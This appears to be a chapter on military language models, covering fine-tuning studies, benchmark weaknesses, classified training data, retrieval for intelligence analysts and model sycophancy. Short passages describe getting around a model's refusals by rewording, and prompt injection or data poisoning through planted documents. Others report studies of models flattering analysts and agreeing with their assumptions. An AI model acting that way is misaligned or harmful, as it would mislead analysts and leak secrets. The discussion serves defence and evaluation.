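A force that wants its own language model usually takes an open-weight model and trains it further on military documents, mainly because general models can misinterpret military vocabulary. Ruiz and Sell (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain*, asked a small general model about getting Class III and Class V supplies to an advancing brigade. The model explained the two classes as consumables and repair parts, but in the US Army's system they are fuel and ammunition. The answer was fluent enough that a hurried reader could easily have missed the mistake. A model that Ruiz and Sell had trained on Army manuals got the two classes right.

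*SALUTE*, a South Korean paper by Park, In and colleagues (2026), is probably the fullest public account of how to adapt a language model to military text. It describes every step from collecting documents to testing the finished model, and reports scores after each stage of training. (The earlier calculation about jammed links used its scores for the adapted model, 86 percent, and for GPT-5, 92 percent.) The team started from Qwen3-8B-Base, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and is small enough to run on a good laptop. Some armed forces would refuse a Chinese base model, but the steps are the same for any other.

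### Cleaning the documents

The raw material was 8,119 public manuals, regulations and guides from the US armed services and the Pentagon, totalling about 126 million tokens. Software converted the PDFs to plain text, kept the headings and split the text into passages at the section breaks. It then removed tables of contents and reference lists, followed by near-duplicate passages, which left about 121 million tokens.

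The collection was too large for people to read and filter, so Park and colleagues had a larger model, Qwen3-30B, score a sample of 15,000 passages. Using separate prompts, the model rated how useful each passage was for military knowledge and how clean and self-contained it was. With a third prompt, it combined the two ratings into a score from 0 to 10. The researchers then trained a small, fast model to predict that score, with an average error of about one point, and ran it on the whole collection. Removing the lowest-scoring 15 percent left 107 million tokens.

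When a stricter filter removed the worst 30 percent of the text, the model scored lower after its first stage of training than it did with no quality filter. Park and colleagues suspect that the stricter filter removed useful military content. That seems plausible, since a messy table of exceptions may be the only place where a rule appears.

### Three stages of training

Continued pretraining uses the same method that first taught the base model language. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. The penalty for each prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If a manual reads "Class V supplies consist of ammunition", a model that gives "ammunition" a 10 percent chance gets a penalty of 2.3, and one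 that gives it 60 percent gets 0.5. Repeated over the whole collection, these small adjustments teach the model the abbreviations and much of the content.

Still, 107 million tokens is too little to train even a small model from scratch, which Ruiz and Sell say takes trillions. The method therefore depends on a base model that can already handle English.

Training on manuals alone can also make a model worse at unrelated tasks such as arithmetic, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The model uses the same parameters for artillery doctrine and arithmetic, and training only on artillery manuals does not penalise it for getting worse at sums. The usual remedy is to mix general text into the military text, so that training also penalises a loss of general ability. Park and colleagues added 10.2 million tokens of ordinary web pages, nearly a tenth of the amount of military text.

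A model trained only on manuals is better at continuing a manual than at answering a staff officer's questions. Supervised fine-tuning therefore trains it on questions paired with answers. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but usually only the tokens in the answer count towards the training loss.

Qwen3-30B generated SALUTE's 255,000 of these question-and-answer pairs. Park and colleagues gave it a tenth of the manual passages and ten years of official military news, most of it American and some from the British Ministry of Defence. Qwen3-30B either rejected each passage or selected one of eight kinds of question for it, such as the purpose of a unit or the conditions under which a rule applies. It then wrote about seven questions for each passage it kept, and answered them using that passage and up to three related ones. Nearly two-thirds of the pairs come from the news,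 so much of the training for the military model consisted of explaining armed services' own announcements.

This stage also included general examples, in much greater numbers. The first round mixed the military pairs with 939,000 general ones, and a shorter second round used the same military pairs with only 100,000 general ones.

In preference training, the last stage, the model sees two answers to the same question, one of them marked as better. Park and colleagues took about 19,000 of their military answers as the better ones. Qwen3-30B wrote a fluent but worse rival to each, with a deliberate fault such as a missing condition or a confusion between two procedures. The training method, direct preference optimisation, compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from the start of the stage. For each pair,

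penalty = −log σ(0.1 × (gain for the better answer − gain for the worse answer))

A gain is how much higher an answer's log-probability is under the model than under the frozen copy, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start both gains are zero and the penalty is 0.69. The penalty falls as the model comes to favour the better answer more strongly than the frozen copy did. The proportions are reversed here because the other 273,000 pairs were general, and the military pairs were included to stop the model from forgetting its military training.

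The three stages together took about 166 hours of computing on Nvidia's B200 chips, or about a week on a single chip, not counting data preparation. That much computing costs less than an armoured vehicle.

### What each stage added

The military test has 973 multiple-choice questions and 2,638 open-ended ones. Another AI model marked the answers to the open-ended questions from 0 to 100. The last column shows the average score on standard tests of general ability, such as science questions and school mathematics.

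| Model | Multiple choice (%) | Open-ended | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, before adaptation | 72.0 | 56.0 | 64.0 |
| After continued pretraining | 78.5 | 60.7 | 63.0 |
| After question-and-answer training | 85.1 | 63.5 | 61.7 |
| After preference training | 86.0 | 64.5 | 64.7 |
| Ordinary Qwen3-8B | 77.3 | 55.2 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 78.1 | 62.8 | 69.1 |
| GPT-5 | 92.2 | 72.3 | 82.4 |

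The rise from 72 to 86 percent overstates what a buyer would gain, because nobody would give staff officers the raw base model. The ordinary Qwen3-8B, which Alibaba has already trained to answer questions, scores 77.3 percent with no military training, so the gain from adaptation is about nine points.

The gains from the stages also overlap. Continued pretraining added 6.5 points when it came first, but when Park and colleagues skipped it and ran only the two later stages, the model still reached 84.6 percent, 14 questions short of the full version. After preference training, the model answered nine more multiple-choice questions correctly, which could be luck. Preference training more clearly improved general ability, which had dipped during the first two stages.

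That recovery was not quite complete. The base model's average leaves out an instruction-following test that the later averages include. On the five tests given to every version, the average fell from 64.0 to 61.1 and then rose to 63.4. On the instruction-following test, the finished model scored 71.0, against 76.3 for the ordinary Qwen3-8B. The lower score is a real drawback for a headquarters, where people often ask for answers in a fixed format.

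Including general examples in the question-and-answer stage limited the damage. When Park and colleagues left them out, the general average dropped to 56.0 instead of 61.7. The military score was also lower, at 81.6 percent against 85.1, so the general examples seem to have helped with military questions as well.

The finished model was weaker on some types of question than the averages suggest. It correctly answered 98 percent of questions about the purpose of exercises and deployments, but only about 80 percent of those about procedures and about the conditions under which a rule applies. Procedures and conditions matter more to a commander, who could look up the purpose of a past exercise when there is time.

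### EdgeRunner 20B and parity with GPT-5

EdgeRunner AI, an American company, had already reported a stronger result in October 2025. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis et al., 2025), written entirely by company employees, describes training gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on 1.6 million records made from military documents and websites. It reports that the adapted model matched or beat GPT-5 on most of the company's military tests while running on a laptop with no network connection.

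The evidence is 12 comparisons, from four tests run at each of three settings for how long the models reason before answering. EdgeRunner 20B won three, lost two and tied seven.

A tie in this count means that the difference between the models could be due to chance. It does not show that they are equally good. On the cyber operations test, which has only 142 questions, EdgeRunner 20B made 39 percent more errors than GPT-5 at the medium setting, and this still counts as a tie. It also tied on the combat medic test at that setting, with 32 percent more errors. At the high setting it made about 69 percent more errors on the medic test, which is one of the two losses.

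The evidence for parity is much stronger on the largest test, which has 5,000 questions on general military knowledge. EdgeRunner 20B made about 5 percent fewer errors than GPT-5 at the two higher settings and about 5 percent more at the lowest. But FitzGerald and colleagues publish only these relative figures, so readers can't tell how often either model was wrong. Five percent fewer errors could mean 19 wrong answers in a hundred instead of 20, or 1.9 instead of 2.

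SALUTE's model trails GPT-5 by six points, while EdgeRunner 20B roughly equals it. These results can both be correct. EdgeRunner AI started from a larger base model that reasons before it answers, and used about six times as many military question-and-answer pairs. Each group also wrote its own tests. EdgeRunner AI created three of its four tests with AI help, using a variant of the process that had produced its training data. The company changed the prompts, removed overlapping items and had three Army officers check the rest, but its model, unlike GPT-5, had still been trained on very similar questions. On the cyber test, the only one a person wrote without AI, EdgeRunner 20B made more errors than GPT-5 at two of the three settings, though the test is too small to be conclusive.

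SALUTE's exam may be biased in the opposite direction, in favour of GPT-5. GPT-5 filtered the questions, removing those whose reference answers it rated as poorly supported, and was then tested on the rest. Some of the removed questions may well have been ones it would have got wrong.

Both groups also made GPT-5 answer from memory. One of EdgeRunner AI's sample questions asks what a medic should do under a particular numbered Army publication, which anyone using GPT-5 in practice would attach. So the parity is mostly in recall of military documents. Such recall is much more useful on a laptop in the field with no connection than in an office with a search tool.

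FitzGerald and colleagues tested the August 2025 version of GPT-5. Newer general models have also overtaken GPT-5 since then, so the claim of parity needs to be tested again.

Rebuilding an adapted model on a newer base takes some care. FitzGerald and colleagues ran more than 40 full training runs. Of two otherwise identical runs, the one with parameter adjustments ten times larger made twice as many errors on the general military test. Adding AI-written examples of step-by-step reasoning made the model worse every time they tried it. The final version kept its general ability, apart from a drop in school mathematics at the lowest reasoning setting.

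### Earlier military models

General models were catching up with adapted ones before either project. Ruiz and Sell, who worked at a US Army research centre, built three generations of a model called TRACLM from about 4,300 public Army documents. The first scored 31 percent on questions from Army courses, the second 58 and the third 70. The third was trained on about 500,000 questions and answers that another AI model generated from the documents. The base model also changed each time, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the better data alone. Meta's general Llama 3 8B, which Ruiz and Sell had not trained on Army text, scored 72.9 percent on the same questions, compared with 69.9 for the third TRACLM. TRACLM still did better on most of the Army language exercises, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

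MilChat, also from 2024, is narrower. According to Park and colleagues, its makers trained it on data about military equipment and used only the question-and-answer stage. Defense Llama is Scale AI's version of Llama 3 for the intelligence market. It is designed for planning operations and analysing targets, and is available only inside controlled US government systems. Scale AI's *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense* says that the company's experts generated the training data and that the model's writing style follows the US intelligence community's guidelines. It mentions a set of Pentagon-specific tests but gives no scores, so outsiders cannot compare Defense Llama with other models.

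### How far to trust the scores

AI models largely produced SALUTE's exam as well as its training data. Qwen3-30B wrote the questions, the reference answers and the wrong options, GPT-5 filtered them, and gpt-oss-120b marked the open-ended answers. The small model's training data therefore included a quarter of a million answers in the style of the reference answers. Surprisingly, the small model outscored Qwen3-30B, which got only 78.1 percent on its own multiple-choice questions without the passages it had used to write them.

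Some of the gain in open-ended scores may come not from the military material but from the general examples that Park and colleagues mixed in, which are from a public collection called Tulu 3. Another 8-billion-parameter model, trained on the Tulu data and on no SALUTE material, scored 60.8 on the open-ended questions, compared with 55.2 for the ordinary Qwen3-8B. It did badly on the multiple-choice questions, at 63 percent, which suggests that training on the Tulu examples produces a style of writing that the marking model scores highly. Separating the two effects would require training Qwen on the general examples alone, and Park and colleagues do not report such a run.

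Two people with defence experience also marked 100 answers from three of the models, and they ranked the models in the same order as the AI marker, with SALUTE's model first. This is decent evidence that the improvement is real, but it is modest. The evaluators' average score for correctness rose from 49.6 out of 100 for the ordinary Qwen3-8B to 55.6 for the adapted model.

Five practitioners from a defence company also checked 400 of the exam questions, and all 400 passed. But a question could fail one criterion and still pass, so one whose only fault was a factual error would have passed. Depending on the criterion, 3 to 13 percent of the practitioners' judgements were fails.

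One published test question asks why Defense Secretary Hegseth thinks that a "blemish-free record" harms the military. SALUTE's model answered well. The ordinary Qwen3-8B objected that the defence secretary was Lloyd Austin, and described James Mattis, a former defence secretary, as Secretary of the Army. Park and colleagues had withheld the passage behind the question from training, but the news collection may well have included other official reports of the same remarks. If so, the question tests whether a model has read recent news, and a search tool would fix that at lower cost. Park and colleagues did try retrieval with the ordinary Qwen3-8B, which raised its score to 80.9 percent, but they had removed the passages containing the answers from its library.

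The sources also limit the results, because all of them are public and in English, and nearly all are American. A model that has mastered them can explain how the US Army says a brigade should be supplied. Working out what an adversary's brigade did last night from three contradictory reports, one of which may have been planted, is a different task, and neither SALUTE nor EdgeRunner 20B includes a test of it.

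Hanwha Systems, a defence company, paid for 96 percent of SALUTE, and three of its employees co-wrote the paper. The company has an interest in showing that adaptation works, but the paper includes a table in which GPT-5 scores well ahead of the adapted model. Park and colleagues offer the model for research only and explicitly rule out its use in real operations, mission-critical settings and autonomous decision support.

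### Training on classified data

An obvious response to these limits is to train models on classified data. MIT Technology Review (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon was discussing secure sites where AI companies could train military versions of their models on such data, and that it expected those versions to be more accurate at certain tasks. At the time, models could read classified documents but were not trained on them. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, training would take place in accredited data centres, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need a security clearance to see any of it. The Pentagon planned to test the approach on unclassified data first.

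Classified data would add material that the public manuals lack, such as real intelligence reports, the reasoning that links their evidence to a conclusion, and the names of equipment that no public document mentions. A model trained on thousands of good assessments might learn which details experienced analysts consider important. It would also learn the mistakes in old reports unless someone had marked the reports that turned out to be wrong. The improvement is still only expected, because no public test compares a model trained on secret reports with a general model that is given the same reports to read.

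The first obstacle is access to data. In *War Machine Learning*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of Turku in Finland, Vasankari (2026) argues that data, more than algorithms, is the main limit on military AI. Useful records are spread across separate systems, and many are of poor quality. In one of Vasankari's studies, models for reading sonar images failed because the sensor data was bad. Experts with security clearance are also scarce. At five minutes per question and answer, one analyst would need more than 21,000 hours, or about 12 years of working time, to write a set the size of SALUTE's. In practice, an AI model would have to write most of the pairs on a classified network, and cleared people would check a sample. This is feasible because commercial frontier models already run on those networks, as Vincent reported. But it would repeat the circularity of SALUTE's exam with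 material that outsiders cannot inspect.

Classification labels determine which documents may go into which model, and many labels are wrong. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) quotes an October memo in which Deputy Defense Secretary Feinberg blames outdated procedures for incorrect classifications and for "trapping vital data in stovepipes". An Air Force notice from August described high error rates, frequent over-classification and a paper backlog of roughly 140 million pages. Over-classification keeps harmless, useful documents out of a model that most of the staff could use, but under-classification is worse because it puts secrets into that model.

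Feinberg's remedy is a pilot, due to start within six months, in which AI tools help to assign the labels. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce mislabelling but might also make mistakes faster. He also worried that an adversary can piece together a secret from many documents that are each harmless. He was talking about releasing documents, but the concern applies even more to training, because language models are very good at combining scattered facts. A model trained only on correctly labelled, unclassified reports might still produce an answer that should be classified higher than any of them.

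A model trained on classified documents can also leak secrets between people with different clearances. Intelligence agencies give each analyst only the secrets that the job requires. When documents are stored in a library, software can check who is asking before it opens one. Training spreads a document's content across billions of parameters that also hold everything else the model has learned, so an agency can't restrict access to that content alone. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, gives the example of an Iraq analyst who could ask such a model for the real names of agents in Asia. Raymond has a commercial interest in the problem, because his company converts agencies' files so that a model can search them in a secure library instead of training on them, but the problem is real. Emily Harding of CSIS, also a former CIA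 analyst, called it a Catch-22: "Feed it enough, it knows too much." Instructing a model to refuse such requests helps only until someone finds a wording that gets around the refusal.

A force could train a separate model for each group of people with the same access, and at SALUTE's prices it could afford the computing, but there could be many groups. Ten compartments allow 1,024 possible combinations of clearances. Even if only a few dozen occur in practice, each would need a model with its own data and tests. A cautious force would probably use training for the vocabulary and house style that everyone with a basic clearance may see, and keep sensitive reports in libraries so that the model retrieves them from there. This also makes a report easier to withdraw, because an official can delete it from a library in minutes, whereas the only sure way to remove it from a trained model is to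 retrain the model without it.

Allies face the same difficulty across borders. Vasankari proposes that they use federated learning, in which each country trains a shared model on its own documents and computers and sends the others only the changes to the model's parameters. A small country would then benefit from far more data than it owns. However, the parameter changes can reveal something about the documents, so each country would have to decide how much it trusts the others before joining.

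## Giving analysts current and traceable answers

An analyst can compare a model's answer with the documents behind it when the model retrieves reports from a library, but not when it relies on facts absorbed in training. US intelligence agencies already have a written standard for what an analyst's answer should contain. Congress demanded common rules after the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, and the result was Intelligence Community Directive 203. The current version is *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies.

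The directive does not mention AI. In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024), a US government intelligence analyst, worked out what an AI tool would have to do to meet two of the directive's nine tradecraft standards. McMahon concluded that tools might well meet them, but that analysts must remain responsible for the result. The table below extends the exercise to the hypothetical warehouse yard with eight new lorries. Its rows on sources and dates also draw on a companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*.

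| The analyst owes the reader | The system would have to display | In the warehouse case |
|---|---|---|
| Source and its quality | The exact passage, its originator and page, and a note on the source's access and motives | A driver who delivered there once and wanted payment |
| Date | When someone observed the fact, as well as when the report came out | Seen on 2 May, reported on 9 May |
| Likelihood | A term from a fixed scale, with its range | "Likely" (55–80%) that the lorries carry missiles |
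| Confidence | A separate statement, with the reason | Low, because everything depends on the driver |
| Assumptions | A list apart from the reported facts, with the effect if one is wrong | The lorries belong to a nearby army unit |
| Alternatives | Another plausible explanation, and what evidence would favour it | Food deliveries, which regular trips to shops would suggest |
| Change | What differs from the last answer, and why | "Roughly even chance" (45–55%) before the driver's report |

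People often confuse likelihood, which describes the event, with confidence, which describes the quality of the evidence. Analysts may not state both in the same sentence. A commander who reads "missile carriers, high confidence" cannot tell which one the writer meant. The directive never defined the confidence levels, and National Intelligence University researchers found that agencies use them inconsistently. A system that merges two agencies' reports could therefore show "moderate confidence" twice with two different meanings. The statements a language model calls "likely" may not come true 55 to 80 percent of the time, and only checking its past answers would show whether they do.

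The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced AI "coworkers" that will draft key judgments and compare drafts with the tradecraft standards, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the agency had also used AI to produce an intelligence report with no human involvement. A model can easily check that a draft has a paragraph on alternatives, but it is much harder to judge whether the alternative is a serious one. A US Air Force intelligence staff still lists how to verify that a model meets the directive as an open research question on the web page for Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*.

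US intelligence officers have rules for citing AI-generated material, which Federal News Network has described. Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University goes further in a CIA journal (2026), recommending that analysts mark what the AI contributed and describe the prompts they used. The prompts matter because the wording of a question can change the answer.

### How retrieval works

Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) describe a retrieval system that runs on a laptop with no outside connection, and they compared it with Brazilian Air Force image analysts. The system retrieves information from technical manuals. The manual used in the trial explains how to recognise radars, antennas and command posts in reconnaissance pictures.

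Before anyone asks a question, software splits the manual into passages of 1,024 tokens. Each passage repeats the last 128 tokens of the one before, so that a sentence at the boundary is less likely to lose its context. The software then removes exact duplicates. For diagrams and tables, one program reads the printed labels and a small vision model writes a description. The labels and description go into the passage with the surrounding text.

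An embedding model then turns each passage into a list of 1,024 numbers. It is trained to give similar lists to passages with similar meanings, even when the wording or language differs. A database stores each list with the document's title and page number.

When an analyst types a question, the same model turns it into a list too, and the system compares the question *q* with every passage *p*:

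similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

The numerator multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The denominator divides by their lengths as vectors, so only their direction affects the result. A result near 1 means a close match. The system keeps the 20 highest-scoring passages.

This search is fast but crude because the embedding model compressed each passage into numbers before the question was asked. A question about which radar measures height might return pages about tall radar masts. A second model therefore processes the question together with each of the 20 candidates and scores how well they match, which would take too long for a whole library. The system drops the poor matches and passes at most five passages to the language model, partly because language models tend to miss material in the middle of a long prompt.

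The language model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen, is instructed to answer from those passages and name its sources. Each passage keeps its page number, so the model can cite a page that the analyst can open.

### The Brazilian pilot

Four image analysts took a ten-question multiple-choice test on antennas and electromagnetic waves, with the manual available. Three got every answer right and the fourth got eight. The system also got eight, which matched the lowest-scoring analyst but was below the four analysts' average of 9.5. The paper's summary nevertheless describes this as matching the human score.

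The system finished in 7.1 minutes when it gave only the letter of each answer, while the analysts took 26.5 minutes on average. When Dantas and colleagues also made it write a justification of two to four lines, it took 20.3 minutes, longer than the fastest analyst, who took 15. An analyst who is accountable for the result needs the justification and time to check it.

Ten questions are also too few to measure accuracy. For a score of 8 out of 10, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true accuracy runs from about 44 to 97 percent. The pilot also did not test the model without the manual. Textbooks cover antenna physics, so the model may have answered some questions from its training data, and the score alone cannot show how much retrieval helped.

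No analyst used the tool. The four analysts wrote a target report by hand and rated the task's mental demand at 6 out of 7, which suggests that help would be useful. So far, Dantas and colleagues have shown that such a system can run on a laptop with an ordinary graphics card. They plan to have the same analysts repeat the task with the system, which would be far more informative. This lack of testing is common. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of work on public sources, found that demonstrations have far outpaced evaluation and that tests with human analysts are largely absent.

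### Data that somebody maintains

The IBM Defense Model, which IBM built with the defence publisher Janes, reads from a database that Janes staff keep up to date with details of military equipment from manufacturers, government statements and air shows. According to Janes (2025), training teaches the model to interpret such data "rather than memorizing static datasets". Officials of the two companies explained in DefenseScoop's *A first look at IBM's new large language model* that the data arrives separately through scheduled secure feeds, and that the model queries it when a user asks something.

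This division of work is sensible, but it makes the quality of the answers depend heavily on Janes, including on how sceptical its staff are of manufacturers' claims at air shows. Ben Conklin, who leads innovation at Janes, told DefenseScoop that most of what the internet holds about the military is wrong and that users of the new model will "get the right answer". Neither company backed this with test results. The comparison also favours the new model, because a general model connected to the same database would no longer depend on the internet.

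A database that changes also makes answers harder to trace. If an assessment written in March cites a radar's range and Janes corrects the figure in June, the link in the assessment will then lead to a number the analyst never saw. Under ODNI's sourcing rules, when an analyst cites a source that can change, the agency must normally keep a record of it for at least a year. A retrieval system should therefore save each entry as it stood when the model read it.

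### How retrieval fails

Sometimes the search misses a passage the model needs. The manual may use a different word from the analyst, or the search may find only two of the three passages an answer requires. If each of the three has an independent 95 percent chance of reaching the model, all three arrive only 86 percent of the time. When a passage is missing, the model may fill the gap from memory and sound just as confident. It is safer for the system to display that it found nothing, though "no report mentions civilians" can easily become "there are no civilians" by the time it reaches a commander.

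A search by similarity also does not rank recent reports higher unless its designers make it do so. An old report about a building can match the question perfectly, so an outdated record like the one at Minab could end up in a fluent summary. Showing the file's date is not enough, because someone may have copied a ten-year-old observation into a new database. The sourcing rules call for a note when the information is much older than the document that contains it.

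A citation can also point to a real source that does not support the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) separates this problem from citations of sources that do not exist, and reports that 3 to 13 percent of cited web addresses are invented. It also quotes a benchmark in which the cited page supported the claim 78 percent of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94 percent for Claude with search. Those products date from about 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But even at 94 percent, an assessment with 20 citations would contain about one that does not support its claim, and at 78 percent about four.

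In a closed library, a simple program can catch invented sources by looking up every document number. Claims that the cited source doesn't support are harder to catch. McMahon gives the example of a surveillance report in which a suspected spy drives through red lights, goes the wrong way down a one-way street and stops at the roadside. A model might summarise this as "evasive" driving and cite the report. The citation would lead to the right page, but the surveillance team never wrote that the driver was evading anyone. McMahon proposes that the tool give the observed facts first, then the interpretation, labelled as such and with its own source.

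A second model can check each claim against the passage cited for it. Small checking models match large ones at a fraction of the cost, according to *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), which studies research by small models on a laptop. The system can also show the original passage next to the claim. US Central Command arrived at a similar approach by trial and error. Its technology chief at the time, Schuyler Moore, said in October 2024 that automatic summaries of meetings had failed because readers disagreed about what was important. The command had more success using a model to lead people to the relevant part of a document, as TechTarget's *Government use of AI by key U.S. military branches* reports. Models have improved a great deal since then, but an analyst who reads the original passage is still more likely to spot a mistake. An earlier experiment described in *Is That Clear?*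 (2026) found that explanations made people rely on a model more, whereas sources helped them reject its wrong answers.

False corroboration is the hardest error to see on the screen. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that the lorries carry missiles, and a report arrives that is three times as likely to appear if they do. The odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75 percent, which is "likely" on the directive's scale. Three independent reports of this quality would raise the odds to 27:1, or 96 percent, which is "almost certain". But if the three reports came from agencies that all got the story from the same driver, the probability is still 75 percent.

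Retrieval can make this worse, because reports that repeat one story resemble each other, and a search by similarity may fill all five places with them. The Brazilian system removes duplicates by comparing a digital fingerprint of each passage, but changing a single word changes the fingerprint, so the system misses paraphrases. Under the sourcing rules, analysts must cite the most original source available and are encouraged to state which sources really corroborate each other. To help them, a system needs a record tracing each report to the person or sensor it came from, so that it can count the three reports as one. Agencies often hide a source's identity, even from each other, so the best they can do may be to share a label that reveals only that two reports have the same origin.

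### Clearances, planted documents and old copies

The system has to apply access rules before the search passes anything to the model, because the model may paraphrase any secret passage in its prompt. A citation can also reveal a secret, such as which foreign service supplied a report. ODNI lets agencies leave out citation details that are more sensitive than the text, as long as a reader with the right clearance can still find the document.

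The Brazilian system keeps search results in memory for an hour to save time. Shortcuts like this are harmless when the documents are manuals but can leak secrets when they are intelligence. If analysts with different clearances shared that memory, one could receive results that the system had fetched for another.

Filtering also means that two analysts with different clearances can ask the same question and get different answers without realising it. A notice that four documents are hidden would alert the analyst who sees less, but in some cases the notice would itself reveal that a secret operation exists.

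An adversary may also plant a document for the system to find. Analysts have long had to consider deception, and ODNI lists it among the factors they should describe when they judge a source. With a language model, text in a document can influence the model as well as the reader. McMahon mentions data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the material a model learns from or reads, and prompt injection, in which a document contains text that the model mistakes for an instruction. Useful precautions include recording who added each document, keeping captured and public material apart from vetted reports, and preventing the model from acting on other systems while it reads untrusted text. None gives complete protection, which is another reason to seek independent sources for an important claim.

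Errors can enter documents without enemy tampering. In the Brazilian system, a vision model replaces each diagram with a written description. If it misreads the diagram, the language model can cite the right page and still give a wrong answer, so the analyst needs to see the original diagram.

A copy on a laptop starts to go out of date when the laptop loses its connection. The Brazilian system clears its stored search results when somebody uploads a new manual, but it cannot do this for a manual it has not received. Each answer should therefore show when the copy was last updated. A delay of a few weeks hardly matters for the shape of a radar antenna, but a vehicle's position may be useless after an hour.

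Withdrawn reports are probably a greater danger than missing ones. If an agency discovers that the driver was lying, it can remove the report from the central library, but the laptop will keep citing it. When the link returns, the laptop should receive the withdrawals first and flag every earlier answer that relied on them. It can flag those answers only if it has logged which passages were used in each one.

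### Models that agree with the analyst

Even with the right documents, a model can produce answers that match what the analyst already believes, which researchers call sycophancy. It comes partly from training, because people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Kwik (2025), in *Digital Yes-Men*, argues that in military use sycophancy would strengthen officers' existing biases and, over time, lead organisations to trust the systems too much. Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* (2025), a summary from the Dutch institute where Kwik works, gives the hypothetical example of a system that reports a target clear of civilians when a family has just moved in to shelter from bombing. Kwik's argument is theoretical, but experiments on civilian subjects have found sycophancy in models.

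In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) wrote 40 debatable questions, on subjects such as hobbies and health, in 11 ways each, for example as a question, a plain statement or a firm conviction. They gave all 440 versions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and had two AI models score the replies for flattery and excessive agreement. Replies to questions showed almost none, while replies to statements and opinions scored 24 percentage points higher. The more certain the user sounded, the more the models agreed.

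Rewording the input as a question reduced sycophancy more than telling the model not to be sycophantic. On the study's statistical scale, where lower is better, replies to statements scored 1.13 with no remedy, 0.51 when the prompt told the model not to be sycophantic, 0.16 when the model first turned the statement into a question, and −0.55 when a separate model did so and passed on only the question. Since the questions had no agreed answers, the scores measure tone and agreement more than error. GPT-5 was much less sycophantic than the older GPT-4o, so the effect may be smaller in current models. Still, the remedy takes almost no effort. An analyst can ask "What is in this yard?" instead of typing "I'm sure these are missile carriers", or the software can reword the input automatically.

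In a retrieval system, the analyst's assumption also affects the search. A request for evidence that the lorries carry missiles will tend to retrieve passages about missiles, so even a model with no tendency to agree with the analyst would be working from a slanted selection. A second search for the rival explanation would help correct this. Feedback can add to the problem. The Brazilian system turns comments on disliked answers into standing instructions for later ones. In testing, a reviewer used this feature to get numbered lists, but an analyst could presumably also use it to discourage a conclusion they disliked.

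Choosing the model with the best test scores may not help either. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) examined fourteen leading models and found that those most likely to be right under neutral wording were often the most easily pushed towards a different conclusion. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that suppressing a model's tendency to agree can also stop it from revising its conclusions for good reasons. If a later surveillance report establishes that the man at the wheel was not the suspect, the model should revise its conclusion at once, whoever points this out.

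Forrest Woolley and Richard McConnell, who teach at the US Army's staff college, propose a model whose role is to disagree. Their "Chief Skeptic", described in Small Wars Journal's *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (2026), would require numerical probabilities and have its users compare competing hypotheses. The comparison is an old CIA method in which the analyst lists the possible explanations, marks each piece of evidence as consistent or inconsistent with each of them, and gives most weight to evidence that separates them. Eight lorries in a yard fit a missile unit and a food depot equally well, so they don't help the analyst choose between the two, however striking the picture is. *Before the Action* (2026) already sets out this method as instructions for models. It also includes instructions for a second method, in which the model assumes that the leading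 hypothesis is wrong and looks for the mistake.

Woolley and McConnell write, with hindsight, that such a tool would have dismantled the case for Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. But it would have relied on the same faulty reporting everyone used, and policymakers could have ignored any weaknesses it flagged. Requiring a numerical estimate also does not provide the data needed to support it.

Some experiments support the idea. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) reviews research which found that people who play devil's advocate often argue weakly because they do not believe what they are saying. A model at least has no career that disagreeing could harm. In one of the experiments, groups making risk predictions examined the information more carefully when a language model challenged them, and their decisions could improve under the right conditions.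 But the researchers could verify the answers to those tasks, while intelligence questions may not have a verifiable answer for years.

A model can produce a plausible objection even to a correct assessment. If one appears under every answer, analysts will probably learn to ignore them. The directive says alternatives are particularly important when uncertainty is high or when an unlikely event would have grave results, so a system could reserve its strongest objections for those cases. If someone is considering an attack on the yard, the question of whether the lorries carry missiles or food is one of those cases.

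## Finding objects in imagery and combining sensor reports

The analyst in the hypothetical case asks about the eight lorries only because a detector marked them. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) is the mapping agency that supplies Maven's detectors. Its director at the time, Whitworth (2025), said in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* that it gets millions of such detections a day. (GEOINT is geospatial intelligence, which comes from imagery and maps.) NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* predicts up to three times as much of this data within five to ten years. Nobody can look at all of it, so analysts may never see an object the detector missed.

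### How a detector learns

People have to label pictures before a detector can learn from them. An analyst draws a box around each vehicle and gives it a class, such as "truck" or "missile launcher", in a form the training software can read. Whitworth called this labelling the essence of machine learning for images (Defense One, 2024).

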